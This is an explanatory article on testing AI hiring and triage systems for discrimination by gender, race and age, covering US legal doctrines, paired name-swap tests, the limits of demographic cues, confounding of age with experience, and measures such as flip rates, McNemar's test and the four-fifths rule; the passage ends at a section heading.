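# Testing AI Agents for Discrimination by Gender, Race and Age

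## What a discrimination check looks for

A discrimination check tests whether an AI system's decisions differ by gender, race, age or another legally protected trait. Organizations increasingly use AI systems to screen job applicants, recommend loans and sort patients by urgency. Many of the newer systems are agents, which use a language model to make or recommend decisions, often in several steps and with tools such as a database search. The methods for checking them are older. Economists developed the most important one by sending fictitious job applications to human employers and counting the replies.

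A company with thousands of résumés on file might fill a vacancy using a hiring system with three components. A retriever, which is a search program, picks out the few hundred résumés that best match the job description. A model reads each of these and scores it from 0 to 100. An agent then reviews the scores and résumés, perhaps looks up a former employer, and decides whom to interview. Applicants see only whether they receive an invitation.

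### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

A protected attribute is a trait for which the law forbids certain kinds of unequal treatment. In US employment, the main law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, also lists disability and age (40 or older) as protected. The age rule protects older people but not younger ones, while the rules on race and sex protect everyone, including men and White applicants.

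The law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person differently because of their group. Lawyers also call it intentional discrimination, a term that fits software awkwardly, but a plaintiff does not need an admission of intent. As Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) explain in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, courts can infer the motive from the difference in treatment. An employer who uses race or sex as a rough guess at productivity also commits disparate treatment, even without disliking the group. This is probably the closer analogy for a model that has learned statistical associations from its training text.

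Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another. The burden alone does not make the rule unlawful: under Title VII, EEOC guidance explains, an employer may keep a test that is job related and consistent with business necessity. The classic case is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Black employees at a generating plant challenged a requirement that workers hold a high school diploma or pass an intelligence test, and as the opinion on FindLaw records, neither requirement was meant to measure the ability to learn a particular job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, puts the same question to AI screeners: does the device measure what the job requires? (Charlotte Burrows formerly chaired the EEOC.)

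Kline and colleagues describe two 2019 EEOC lawsuits that show the difference between disparate impact and disparate treatment. One accused a trucking company of using a physical abilities test that had a disparate impact on women. The other accused a retail chain of disparate treatment, after staff at two stores told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs.

The second doctrine is under political attack. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that disparate impact, as courts now interpret it, is unconstitutional. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson respond that the standard is in the text of the statute and that such opinions do not bind courts, according to an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Even if the legal rule changes, the distinction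 between the two doctrines still matters for measurement, because a system can have either problem without the other.

Suppose the hiring system's scoring model rates 100 men and 100 women, and the women are stronger candidates on the whole. With names hidden, the model would score 40 women and 30 men high enough for an interview. With names showing, it takes a few points off every résumé with a woman's name, and ten of those women fall below the cutoff. The agent then invites 30 men and 30 women. There is no disparate impact, because the selection rates are equal, but there is disparate treatment, because ten women lost an interview due to their sex.

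The retriever might instead discard any résumé with a gap of more than six months between jobs, with names hidden from every component. If 30 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men have such a gap, 70 women and 90 men go on to the scoring model. No individual's result depends on sex, because the rule also rejects men with the same gap, but it removes women at three times the rate of men. Unless the employer can show that an unbroken work history matters for the job, this is disparate impact without disparate treatment.

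### What a system writes and what it allocates

A language model can also do harm by how it describes people. If the scoring model's summaries call men decisive and women pleasant, that is a representational harm, a harm in how a group is portrayed. An allocative harm is one in who gets the interview, the loan or the hospital bed. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents in hiring, lending and medical triage, takes this distinction from earlier work by Blodgett and colleagues. The well-known bias benchmarks for language models grade whether a model chooses sentences with or without a stereotype, so they measure representational harm but not allocative harm.

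For agents, fair decisions matter more than fair wording, because the decisions determine someone's access to work, money or care. Even-handed wording is also weak evidence that the decisions are fair. Scores of 70.2 and 69.8 rate two candidates almost equally, but with a cut-off at 70 only one of them gets an interview. Morla and colleagues use the term "masking" for even-handed wording that accompanies unequal actions. They treat it as a hypothesis, and the four models they tested did not show it in the form they had predicted. Masking is still logically possible, and only a test of a system's decisions can show whether it occurs in that system.

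### The two basic checks

A paired test is one way to check whether a signal of group membership changes a system's decision. A tester submits the same résumé twice, once under the name Emily Walsh and once under the name Lakisha Washington, and compares the results. The name is the cue, the detail that indicates which group the person belongs to. All the versions of one résumé form a matched set. Since everything but the cue stays fixed, a consistent difference in the results comes from the cue.

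The other check uses the system's decisions about real applicants instead of invented ones. It compares outcomes by group, such as the share of female applicants and the share of male applicants who got an interview. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, which employers often do not know. On its own, the check also cannot show why the shares differ. The system may be treating people unequally, a neutral rule may affect the groups differently, or one group's applicants may have been better qualified in this pool.

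The two checks give opposite results in each of the imagined cases above. The model that marks women down passes the comparison of outcomes, because the numbers are equal at 30 each, but fails the paired test. The retriever that discards candidates with gaps in employment passes the paired test, because changing the name doesn't change the result, but fails the comparison of outcomes.

Something similar happens with real applications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a recorded interview. They coded each applicant's race and gender by hand from the interview videos, had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, give each applicant a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5, and compared outcomes across groups. The results depended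 on the score required to advance. With a minimum of 3, the groups advanced at nearly equal rates. With a minimum of 4, White applicants advanced more often than Black and Hispanic applicants. With a minimum of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants advanced more often than White applicants, and women more often than men, though with so few applicants these estimates were imprecise.

None of that showed whether the model was responding to race or gender. So the team made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and a few other details that signalled race or gender. On this paired test, the model scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. Seven other models of the time mostly showed the same pattern. The outcome comparison at the cut-off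 of 4 had favoured White applicants, but the two results are compatible because the real applicants differed in more than their names.

The same study also shows why a paired test is not enough on its own. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the ratios between the groups' selection rates hardly changed. Language models could still infer race and gender fairly accurately from the remaining text. A system that never receives a name will almost by definition pass any test that only swaps names, but it could still mark people down for a group it has inferred from other details.

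### Where the paired test came from

Economists turned to fictitious applicants because comparisons of real workers left the cause of any gap between groups in dispute. If Black workers earn less than White workers with similar schooling, the employer may be discriminating, or may have seen something in the interview that no survey records. Some researchers sent trained actors to interviews in matched pairs, one from each group. But no two people are identical, and the actors knew the study's purpose, which could affect how they behaved.

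For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They sent 4,870 invented résumés, usually four to an ad, and randomly gave each one a distinctively White or distinctively Black name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. At those rates, an applicant with a White name needed about ten applications for one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about fifteen. The researchers estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience did. The gap remained when the résumés were stronger, which raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

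When the same data are counted by ad, employers treated the two groups equally for about 88% of the ads, nearly always because they called nobody. They favored the White applicants for about 8.4% and the Black applicants for about 3.5%. The overall gap is therefore a net figure, which offsets some of the unequal treatment favoring White applicants with unequal treatment favoring Black applicants.

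Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged their study's weaknesses. It measured callbacks rather than job offers, and it covered only newspaper ads, which are one of several ways to find work. It also signaled race through names, which some employers may not have noticed or connected with race.

Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale between 2019 and 2021. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Each job received up to eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones within 30 days, a gap of 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other résumé details. The contact rate was 0.6 points lower for applicants whose birth dates implied an age over 40.

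The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women did equally well overall because some firms favored men and others favored women, so an auditor who looked only at the overall gender figure would have missed this discrimination. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms.

By then applications went through online portals, so software may have influenced some of these decisions. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little by which outside company ran the portal, and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between firms.

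With a language model in the employer's place, a tester can do what neither team could. Nobody can send a recruiter the same résumé twice under two names without arousing suspicion, so the field experiments sent different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. A model can receive the identical résumé under every name in the set. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, have done this with 14 language models, using names and résumé-building rules from the two field experiments. (They give the human gap in the later one as 1.6 points, which is lower than the headline figure of 2.1 that Kline and colleagues report.)

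### When the decision has several parts

The field experiments record only whether an application leads to a call, and Kline and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their data which policy or practice inside a firm produces its gap. The builder of an AI hiring system can test the components inside it. Morla and colleagues define the disparity at a single component as the difference between two runs that differ only in the group signal entering that component.

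Testing the retriever, the scoring model and the agent separately, and repairing whichever fails, does not show that the overall result is fair, because each test covers only that component's step. A paired test of the scoring model, for example, does not cover the people whose résumés the retriever never passed to it.

Correcting a bias in one component can also make the whole system less equal. Suppose 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, are on file. The retriever favors men and forwards 50 men and 40 women to the scoring model. The scoring model favors women and advances 50% of the women but only 40% of the men. The agent interviews everyone who advances, which is 20 men and 20 women. If an engineer then corrects the scoring model so that it advances 40% of each group, the agent interviews 20 men and 16 women.

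In this example, a test of the retriever would at least have found the other half of the problem. Testing components individually may not always reveal even part of a problem. Morla and colleagues point to a simulation of credit scoring by several agents, in which Madigan and colleagues reported a bias they could not trace to any single agent.

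## How a test signals gender, race and age

To run a paired test, a tester has to tell the system which group an applicant belongs to, and every way of doing that also conveys something else. A first name that suggests race and gender can also suggest social class, and a graduation year that suggests age also suggests how long someone has been working. If the output changes when the cue changes, the tester knows that the cue caused the difference, but not which of the things it suggests was responsible.

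### What a name carries

Names are the usual cue, because the field experiments used them and nearly every application has one. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) notes that a name is an imperfect signal of race, since it also conveys education, income and citizenship. A model that scores an applicant named Lakisha below one named Emily may be responding to race, to a guess about her parents' income, or to how often each name appeared in its training text.

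Using several names per group helps average out the quirks of individual names, but it does not remove the effect of a trait that most of the group's names share, such as being rare. Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that with only one name per group, a tester cannot tell a quirk of that name from an effect of the group. They used two names per group, and Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each.

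A name's rarity matters because language models process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. The program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, usually keeps a common word as a single token but breaks a rare one into several. For example, a tokenizer may keep Emily whole but split Emilee into "Emi" and "lee" (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*).

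Nayeem and Rafiei ran nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter rolls through the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12. Among 7,469 fairly common names with clear racial and gender associations, 47.2% of the typically White names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of the typically Black names. Among names grouped by both race and gender, the share ranged from 64.8% for White men's names to 12.1% for Black women's. Name frequency and length explain some of these differences, but gaps remained after they adjusted for both.

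The way a model splits names into tokens could look like racial bias. A model might give slightly lower scores to anyone whose name is split into several tokens, whatever their race. A test that compares typical White names with typical Black names would then show a racial gap if the Black names were split more often, even though a White applicant called Emilee would lose the same points.

The evidence that models behave this way is mixed. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which wrong answers each name led a model to choose. With BERT, an older language model, the pattern of wrong answers differed by race among names with the same number of tokens, and by number of tokens among names of the same race and gender. Two other older models showed the same tendencies more weakly.

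Nayeem and Rafiei tested three newer models, using 200 pairs of names matched on race, gender, frequency and length. One name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three. They measured how strongly each model leaned toward favorable or unfavorable adjectives for the person partway through its computation. Single-token and multi-token names got systematically different scores in hiring, lending, medical and fellowship scenarios. These are internal scores, not decisions. The researchers also couldn't see how often each name had appeared in training, so the splitting may not be the cause. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) found in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* that the number of tokens had little effect on which of two names small models preferred.

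A similar doubt applies to search models. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) measured how far a search model's match scores moved after small edits to a text. Swapping one person's name for another moved the score by 11.4% on average, and swapping invented strings of letters moved it by 13.7%. Each figure comes from only five pairs of substitutions, but it would be rash to treat a name effect in such a model as a response to race without a control like the invented strings.

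The mechanism makes little difference to the applicant. An and Rudinger argue that even if token splitting explained the whole gap, the harm would still differ by race. The mechanism matters more to whoever has to fix the system. It may also matter legally, because a penalty on rare spellings looks more like a neutral rule with an unequal effect than like unequal treatment by race.

### Other cues and what comes with them

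Pronouns indicate gender more clearly than most names do, but many applicants leave them off, so including "she/her" may also suggest something about the applicant's age or politics. The title "Mrs." reveals that a woman is married, whereas "Mr." is used for both married and single men. Keita and colleagues tested whether this affected the salaries that five models estimated for applicants, and found an effect only in GPT-3.5.

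A tester can instead state the attribute, for example by writing that the applicant is a Black woman. This leaves the model little to infer and changes nothing else in the case, but real résumés rarely contain such a sentence. Developers also train models to respond carefully to protected attributes, and Young and Matthews warn that a label could therefore trigger a guarded answer that a name would not. In their own tests on pain treatment, neither cue produced a group difference that survived statistical correction. Labels can also exaggerate differences between groups. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six cues for the same imagined users and found larger differences with highly explicit cues than with subtle ones.

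Affiliations are more realistic, because applicants do list a society for Black engineers or a Hispanic student association. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that ordinary résumé prose can reveal someone's background even without a name. But an affiliation may also show leadership or professional interest, and a second language is a skill. Keita and colleagues ended each résumé with a clause of this kind and checked whether four models could identify the intended group. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the White version only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparisons with the White version therefore largely compared an applicant whose ethnic background was visible with one whose background was not.

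The same team also added wording that people often use for men or for women, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. The models estimated higher salaries for the male versions. To find out why, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest. Treating the whole gap as a response to the applicant's stated gender would therefore considerably overestimate that response.

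Dialect changes a message more than the other signals do. Rewriting a message in African American Vernacular English signals race, but it also changes the grammar and vocabulary, and a reader may take it as a sign of region, class or informality. Not all Black Americans use the dialect, and some people who aren't Black do.

### Different cues can give opposite answers

These complications would matter less if every cue for a group led to the same conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is true. The researchers used questions whose answers should not depend on the asker's race or gender: whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to ask for, and whether an employer is breaking the law. They signaled the asker's race or gender through a first name,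 a stated label, an earlier conversation with someone from the group or, for race only, dialect. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models.

For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given with no cue. They then correlated these shifts between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean the shifts from two cues rise and fall together across the questions, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship.

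| Cues compared, same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Names and stated labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The correlation between Black and White versions of a prompt was 0.98 when both used the same kind of cue, but only 0.66 between versions that signaled the same race with different kinds of cue. The kind of cue therefore mattered more than the race it signaled. Some of this effect is probably due to format, since adding any line about the user may shift the answers a little.

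The direction of the gap was also unstable. For both race and gender, at least two cues pointed in clearly opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations of task and model. Tonneau and colleagues took the direction that most cues agreed on as the reference and calculated that a test with a single cue would contradict it 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely contradicted the majority, but this offers limited reassurance because three of the cues were lists of names that behave almost identically and so helped to form that majority.

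One reason for the disagreement is that models recognize some cues much better than others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a stated label, 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. If a name test finds no gap, the model may be treating the groups equally, or it may not have connected the name with a group.

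The other reason is that a cue carries more than the identity it signals. The smaller model OLMo-2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It was apparently reacting to the language itself, but people who write in the dialect would still receive different advice.

A test result therefore holds for the cue tested. An auditor who finds that a model treats swapped names alike can't conclude that it treats Black and White applicants alike. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each one separately. The choice of cues should depend on what the system will receive. Names, affiliations and dates matter for a résumé screener, while dialect and conversation history matter more for a chatbot that gives advice. A drawback of realistic cues is that they tend to carry the most information besides group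 membership.

### Separating age from experience

Age is harder to signal cleanly than gender or race. Names go in and out of fashion, but a name popular in the 1980s still belongs to many younger people. Testers therefore mostly rely on dates, but dates on a résumé also give information about the applicant's career.

A test might give a model two applicants for an accounting job in 2026, both of whom finished college at 22. One graduated in 2008, is now 40 and has worked in accounting for 18 years. The other graduated in 1993, is 55 and has worked in accounting for 33 years. The model scores them 78 and 84. It may have added 6 points for the extra experience and ignored age, or it may have added 12 points for experience and subtracted 6 for age. The second would be age discrimination even though the older applicant scored higher. These two résumés cannot show which it did, and neither could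 hundreds more built the same way, because every additional year of age comes with an additional year of accounting experience.

Now suppose that both applicants were schoolteachers until they moved into accounting in 2016, with their ages and graduation years unchanged. Each has ten years of accounting experience, but the 40-year-old taught for 8 years and the 55-year-old for 23. If the model now scores the 40-year-old 72 and the 55-year-old 66, accounting experience cannot explain the difference. If the effects of age and experience add together, this also explains the first comparison, where the model added 12 points for experience and took off 6 for age.

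Even this separation is incomplete, because the older applicant also taught for longer and changed careers at 45 instead of 30, and the model may be reacting to those differences. A 55-year-old's résumé has 15 more years to fill or leave blank than a 40-year-old's, and a careful tester would try both versions.

In medicine, age can also change the right answer. Chest pain is more worrying in a 75-year-old than in a 25-year-old, so identical treatment is the wrong standard. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage that judged decisions against patients' outcomes. The audit found harmful changes in priority linked to age, but none linked to race.

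### What age tests have found

The problem of experience has already affected published results. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a July audit of résumé evaluation by three current models, first checked that the models could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones. It then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and adding typical employer language about "culture fit". It found one systematic preference, for candidates who looked more experienced. Most of this preference, which could easily have been reported as a finding about age, came from how the researchers had built the résumés. A modest effect remained when the prompt was casual.

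The best-known study of age and language models has a similar weakness. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés and then grade them. They ran the experiment in June 2024 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Most of the résumés were for named applicants, with 20 résumés for each combination of 32 names (16 women's and 16 men's) and 54 occupations. The prompt asked for a date of birth, a graduation date, the years of relevant experience and a list of skills.

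With a woman's name, the model invented an applicant who was 1.6 years younger on average, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of experience than with a man's name, although US census data show no clear age difference between working men and women. This complicates tests for gender discrimination, because replacing a man's name with a woman's on a résumé without dates may also change the applicant's apparent age.

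The model then graded each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher grades, with a correlation of 0.27 between age and grade. After adjusting for occupation and name, each year of age was associated with an extra 0.04 points, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. Grades rose more with age for men, and older men received the highest grades. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

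The grades are much weaker evidence about age than the invented biographies are. The model made up each applicant's age and career together, so older applicants would usually have had more experience, as in the first pair of accountants. The reported analysis adjusted for occupation and name but not for years of experience, so Guilbeault and colleagues may have measured a preference for long careers.

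Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, came closer to isolating age. They used labor market data to create vacancies in 76 occupations, with two plausible applicants for each, and asked models which applicant to call back. For one of the two, they changed only the name and the college graduation date, which implied an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They gave each model every version 20 times, reversing the order of the applicants in half the trials.

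The researchers tested ten open models, each in two versions. A base model has learned only to predict text, whereas a post-trained model has been trained further to follow instructions and give preferred kinds of answers. Post-training shifted callbacks against older applicants by 3.6 percentage points, and the shift went in that direction in eight of the ten models. This figure is the change between versions, not the full gap between older and younger applicants. For the Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, they traced the change to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also improved the model's ability to pick the better-matched applicant the most.

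This design also has a weakness, because a list of jobs and skills that looks impressive eight years after college may look thin thirty years after. Part of the shift against older applicants could be a growing sensitivity to how much a person has achieved in the time available. Worryingly, each study's design would push its result in the direction observed. Older applicants did well in the study that probably gave them longer careers, and lost ground in the one that gave them the same career spread over more years.

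Bhetwal and colleagues signaled age with first names instead of dates. They gave five small models a sentence with a blank, such as one about someone's 45th birthday, and asked which of two names fitted better. Over 300,000 responses, four of the five models favored names popular in the 1980s over names popular in the 2010s. This has little bearing on hiring, because anyone born in the 2010s is at most 16 years old. The test therefore compares adults with children, and the older name is the better answer in a sentence about a 20-year high school reunion. The order of the names also mattered more than their age. The models were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the name listed first as the one listed second. The researchers describe the task as contrived.

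### Why agreeing with a statement is weak evidence

A quicker way to look for age bias is to ask a model directly about older workers. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, the statement "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers." They also gave the models the same statement with "younger" and "older" swapped. Each model answered 720 times across 12 languages.

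The researchers scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. They flipped the sign for the reverse statement, so a negative average always meant a lean toward older workers. Nine of the ten models had negative averages, ranging from −0.09 for GLM-4.7 Flash to −0.77 for Llama 4 Maverick. The tenth, MiMo V2 Flash, averaged 0.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

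Each overall score is the mean of a model's scores on two opposite statements. GPT-5.2 averaged −1.47 on the statement favoring younger workers and +0.91 on the reverse statement, for an overall score of −0.28. The sign is flipped on the reverse statement, so +0.91 means that GPT-5.2 also disagreed that older workers are the better choice. Guey and colleagues describe such scores as weak agreement, but their overall averages only work out if the scores represent disagreement. On that reading, Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that favored older workers on both statements. Gemini 3 Flash was almost neutral on the reverse statement, and the other eight models rejected both generalizations. In most cases, then, a lean toward older workers means that the model objected more strongly to the claim that younger workers are better than to the reverse.

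Even if a model fully agreed with the statement, that would reveal little about hiring, because the statement is about organizations in general and doesn't involve a vacancy or applicants' qualifications. Models also learn in training to be careful with claims about protected groups, and that caution may not carry over to a task in which age appears only as a date. Bhetwal and colleagues cite a similar example for gender from a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues. GPT-4 rejected the claim that women are bad managers but still preferred men's names when choosing someone to lead a management workshop.

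On age, Bone and colleagues found that model choices shifted against older applicants after post-training, while Guey and colleagues found that model opinions slightly favored them. The two studies used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But even a single hiring model could disagree with both BiasLab statements every time and still score every applicant who graduated in 1993 six points lower.

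## How unequal treatment is measured

A paired test produces a table of decisions or scores, with a row for each case and a column for each group. Testers can summarize the table in several ways, and a system that looks fair on one measure can look unfair on another.

### Gap and flip rate

The group gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. The flip rate is the share of matched sets in which changing the cue changes the decision, in either direction. In a test of White and Black names with $n$ pairs of résumés, let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, and $c$ the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. Pairs with two yeses or two noes affect both groups' rates equally, so they cancel out:

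$$\text{group gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues, who ran the 14-model hiring test, reported that GPT-3.5 advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is therefore 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names, and the flip rate is 1,396/24,024, or 5.8%.

The gap shows whether one group loses out overall. The flip rate shows how often the outcome changes with the name, but not who benefits. It is always at least as large as the gap and can be much larger. If both counts had been 698, the gap would have been zero and the flip rate still 5.8%. An employer who looked only at group totals would have seen nothing wrong, although 1,396 candidates would have been turned down with a résumé that succeeded under another name.

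The same distinction applies to scores. Suppose a model scores the woman's version of three résumés 6 points higher, 6 points lower and 3 points higher than the man's version. The average difference, which corresponds to the gap, is 1 point in the women's favor. The average size of the difference, ignoring direction, is 5 points and corresponds to the flip rate.

### Could the gap be chance?

If the name made no difference, the pairs with split decisions should favor each group about equally often. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too lopsided to be chance. It ignores the pairs in which both candidates got the same answer. The version that Gao and colleagues used subtracts 1 to allow for the fact that counts are whole numbers:

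$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1396} \approx 186$$

If there were no real difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 186 practically rules out chance.

The statistic grows with the number of pairs as well as with the gap, so a large statistic does not necessarily mean a large gap. A test with a hundredth as many pairs, 240, might have split 10 to 4. Its gap would be slightly larger, at 2.5 points, but its statistic would be only 1.8.

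McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. These pairs were not fully independent, because Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, and a model that reacts to names in one of those pairs may well do so in the other three. The researchers therefore also calculated a range of uncertainty for the gap by repeatedly resampling whole postings instead of single pairs. The range was 1.82 to 2.43 points, well above zero.

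### Equal averages with unequal risk

*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes level bias, in which one group does worse on average, from spread bias, in which one group's results vary more. If a model scores three men 65, 70 and 75 and three equally qualified women 50, 70 and 90, both groups average 70, so comparing averages would not reveal the difference in spread. Interview rates would favor women with a cut-off of 80, which only one woman meets, but men with a cut-off of 60, which everyone except one woman meets.

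Wang and colleagues tested for both with 300 real résumés and ten language models. Each model scored three versions of every résumé from 0 to 10, one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with no gender line. The researchers then ranked the three versions of each résumé from 1 to 3. For seven of the ten models, the male version ranked significantly lower in at least one of three industries, and none of the ten showed spread bias.

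Ranking removes the large differences between strong and weak résumés, which makes a small but consistent preference easier to detect. When the researchers tested the raw scores instead, they found no significant differences, which they suggest was because the scores varied too much. But ranking treats a lead of half a point like a lead of five, so the finding of no spread bias is only weak evidence of how widely the raw scores varied.

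### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio compares selection rates by division instead of subtraction. For a group $g$ with selection rate $s_g$, it is

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{s_g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

The best-known threshold for the ratio of selection rates between groups comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. They apply the ratio to the whole selection process first, and usually examine its components only if the whole process shows adverse impact. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age.

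Morla and colleagues report results for 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, and found one impact ratio below the threshold. A hiring model advanced 50.0% of applications with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, for a ratio of 0.774. The test had 24 profiles, each submitted twice, so the rates correspond to 24 and 31 of 48 decisions. If the model had advanced one more application with a White man's name, the ratio would have been 25/31, or 0.81, and the model would have passed.

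With few applicants, the four-fifths rule often flags differences that are due to chance. Suppose 48 men and 48 women apply, and each has a 50% chance of selection regardless of sex. One group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about a quarter of the time. Matched sets reduce this problem, because every group has the same mix of strong and weak profiles.

In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim compare two firms. One hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the other hired 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. At both firms, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men instead. The evidence against the larger firm is stronger, but the difference still isn't statistically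 significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the same difference in rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Raghavan and Kim stress that the rule has never been a legal definition of discrimination. The guidelines make exceptions for small numbers, and courts generally rely on significance tests. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) counts a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. It checks each position separately because one vendor's software may serve many employers.

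The rule can also miss discrimination. Kline and colleagues found contact rates of 23.0% for Black names and 25.1% for White names. The ratio is 0.92, which passes easily, although the experiment left little doubt that race affected the outcome. When most people succeed, the ratio can stay close to 1 even if failure rates differ widely. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.97, yet the second group is rejected two and a half times as often.

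Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in their data. Every combination of model and industry that failed the four-fifths rule also showed a significant difference in ranks, but so did some that passed. This is partly because their version of the ratio counts a tie as a success for both sexes. Suppose a model compares a man's and a woman's version of each of 100 résumés. It ranks the two versions equally for 80 résumés, prefers the woman's for 18 and prefers the man's for 2. Counting ties, the man's version succeeds 82 times and the woman's 98 times, so the ratio is 0.84, which passes. Yet if the model had no preference, a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 2 would occur only about once in 2,500 tests.

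The guidelines may not last much longer. In July 2026 the federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its own regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, with final action projected for November and an effective date in January 2027. The ratio will probably stay in use, since it is easy to calculate and other rules, such as New York City's law on automated hiring tools, also use it.

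### When the same input gets different answers

A language model may score the same résumé 72 on one run and 76 on the next, because it usually picks its words partly at random. The noise floor is the difference between runs on the same input. Testers measure it by submitting the same version of each case more than once.

Setting a model's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the noise but may not remove it. Morla and colleagues ran one open model at temperature zero under 15 combinations of task and prompt. The model always gave the same score to the same input in only five of them.

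Noise affects the flip rate more than the gap. Random changes are as likely to help one group as the other, so over many pairs they largely cancel out of the gap, but each one adds to the flip rate. If a model gives a different answer for 4% of résumés when the same résumé is submitted again, a 5.8% flip rate between names is much weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it first appears. Gao and colleagues, who reported the 5.8% rate, set the temperature to zero and treated each answer as fixed, so they did not measure how often answers changed for identical résumés.

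### Comparing six groups with two runs

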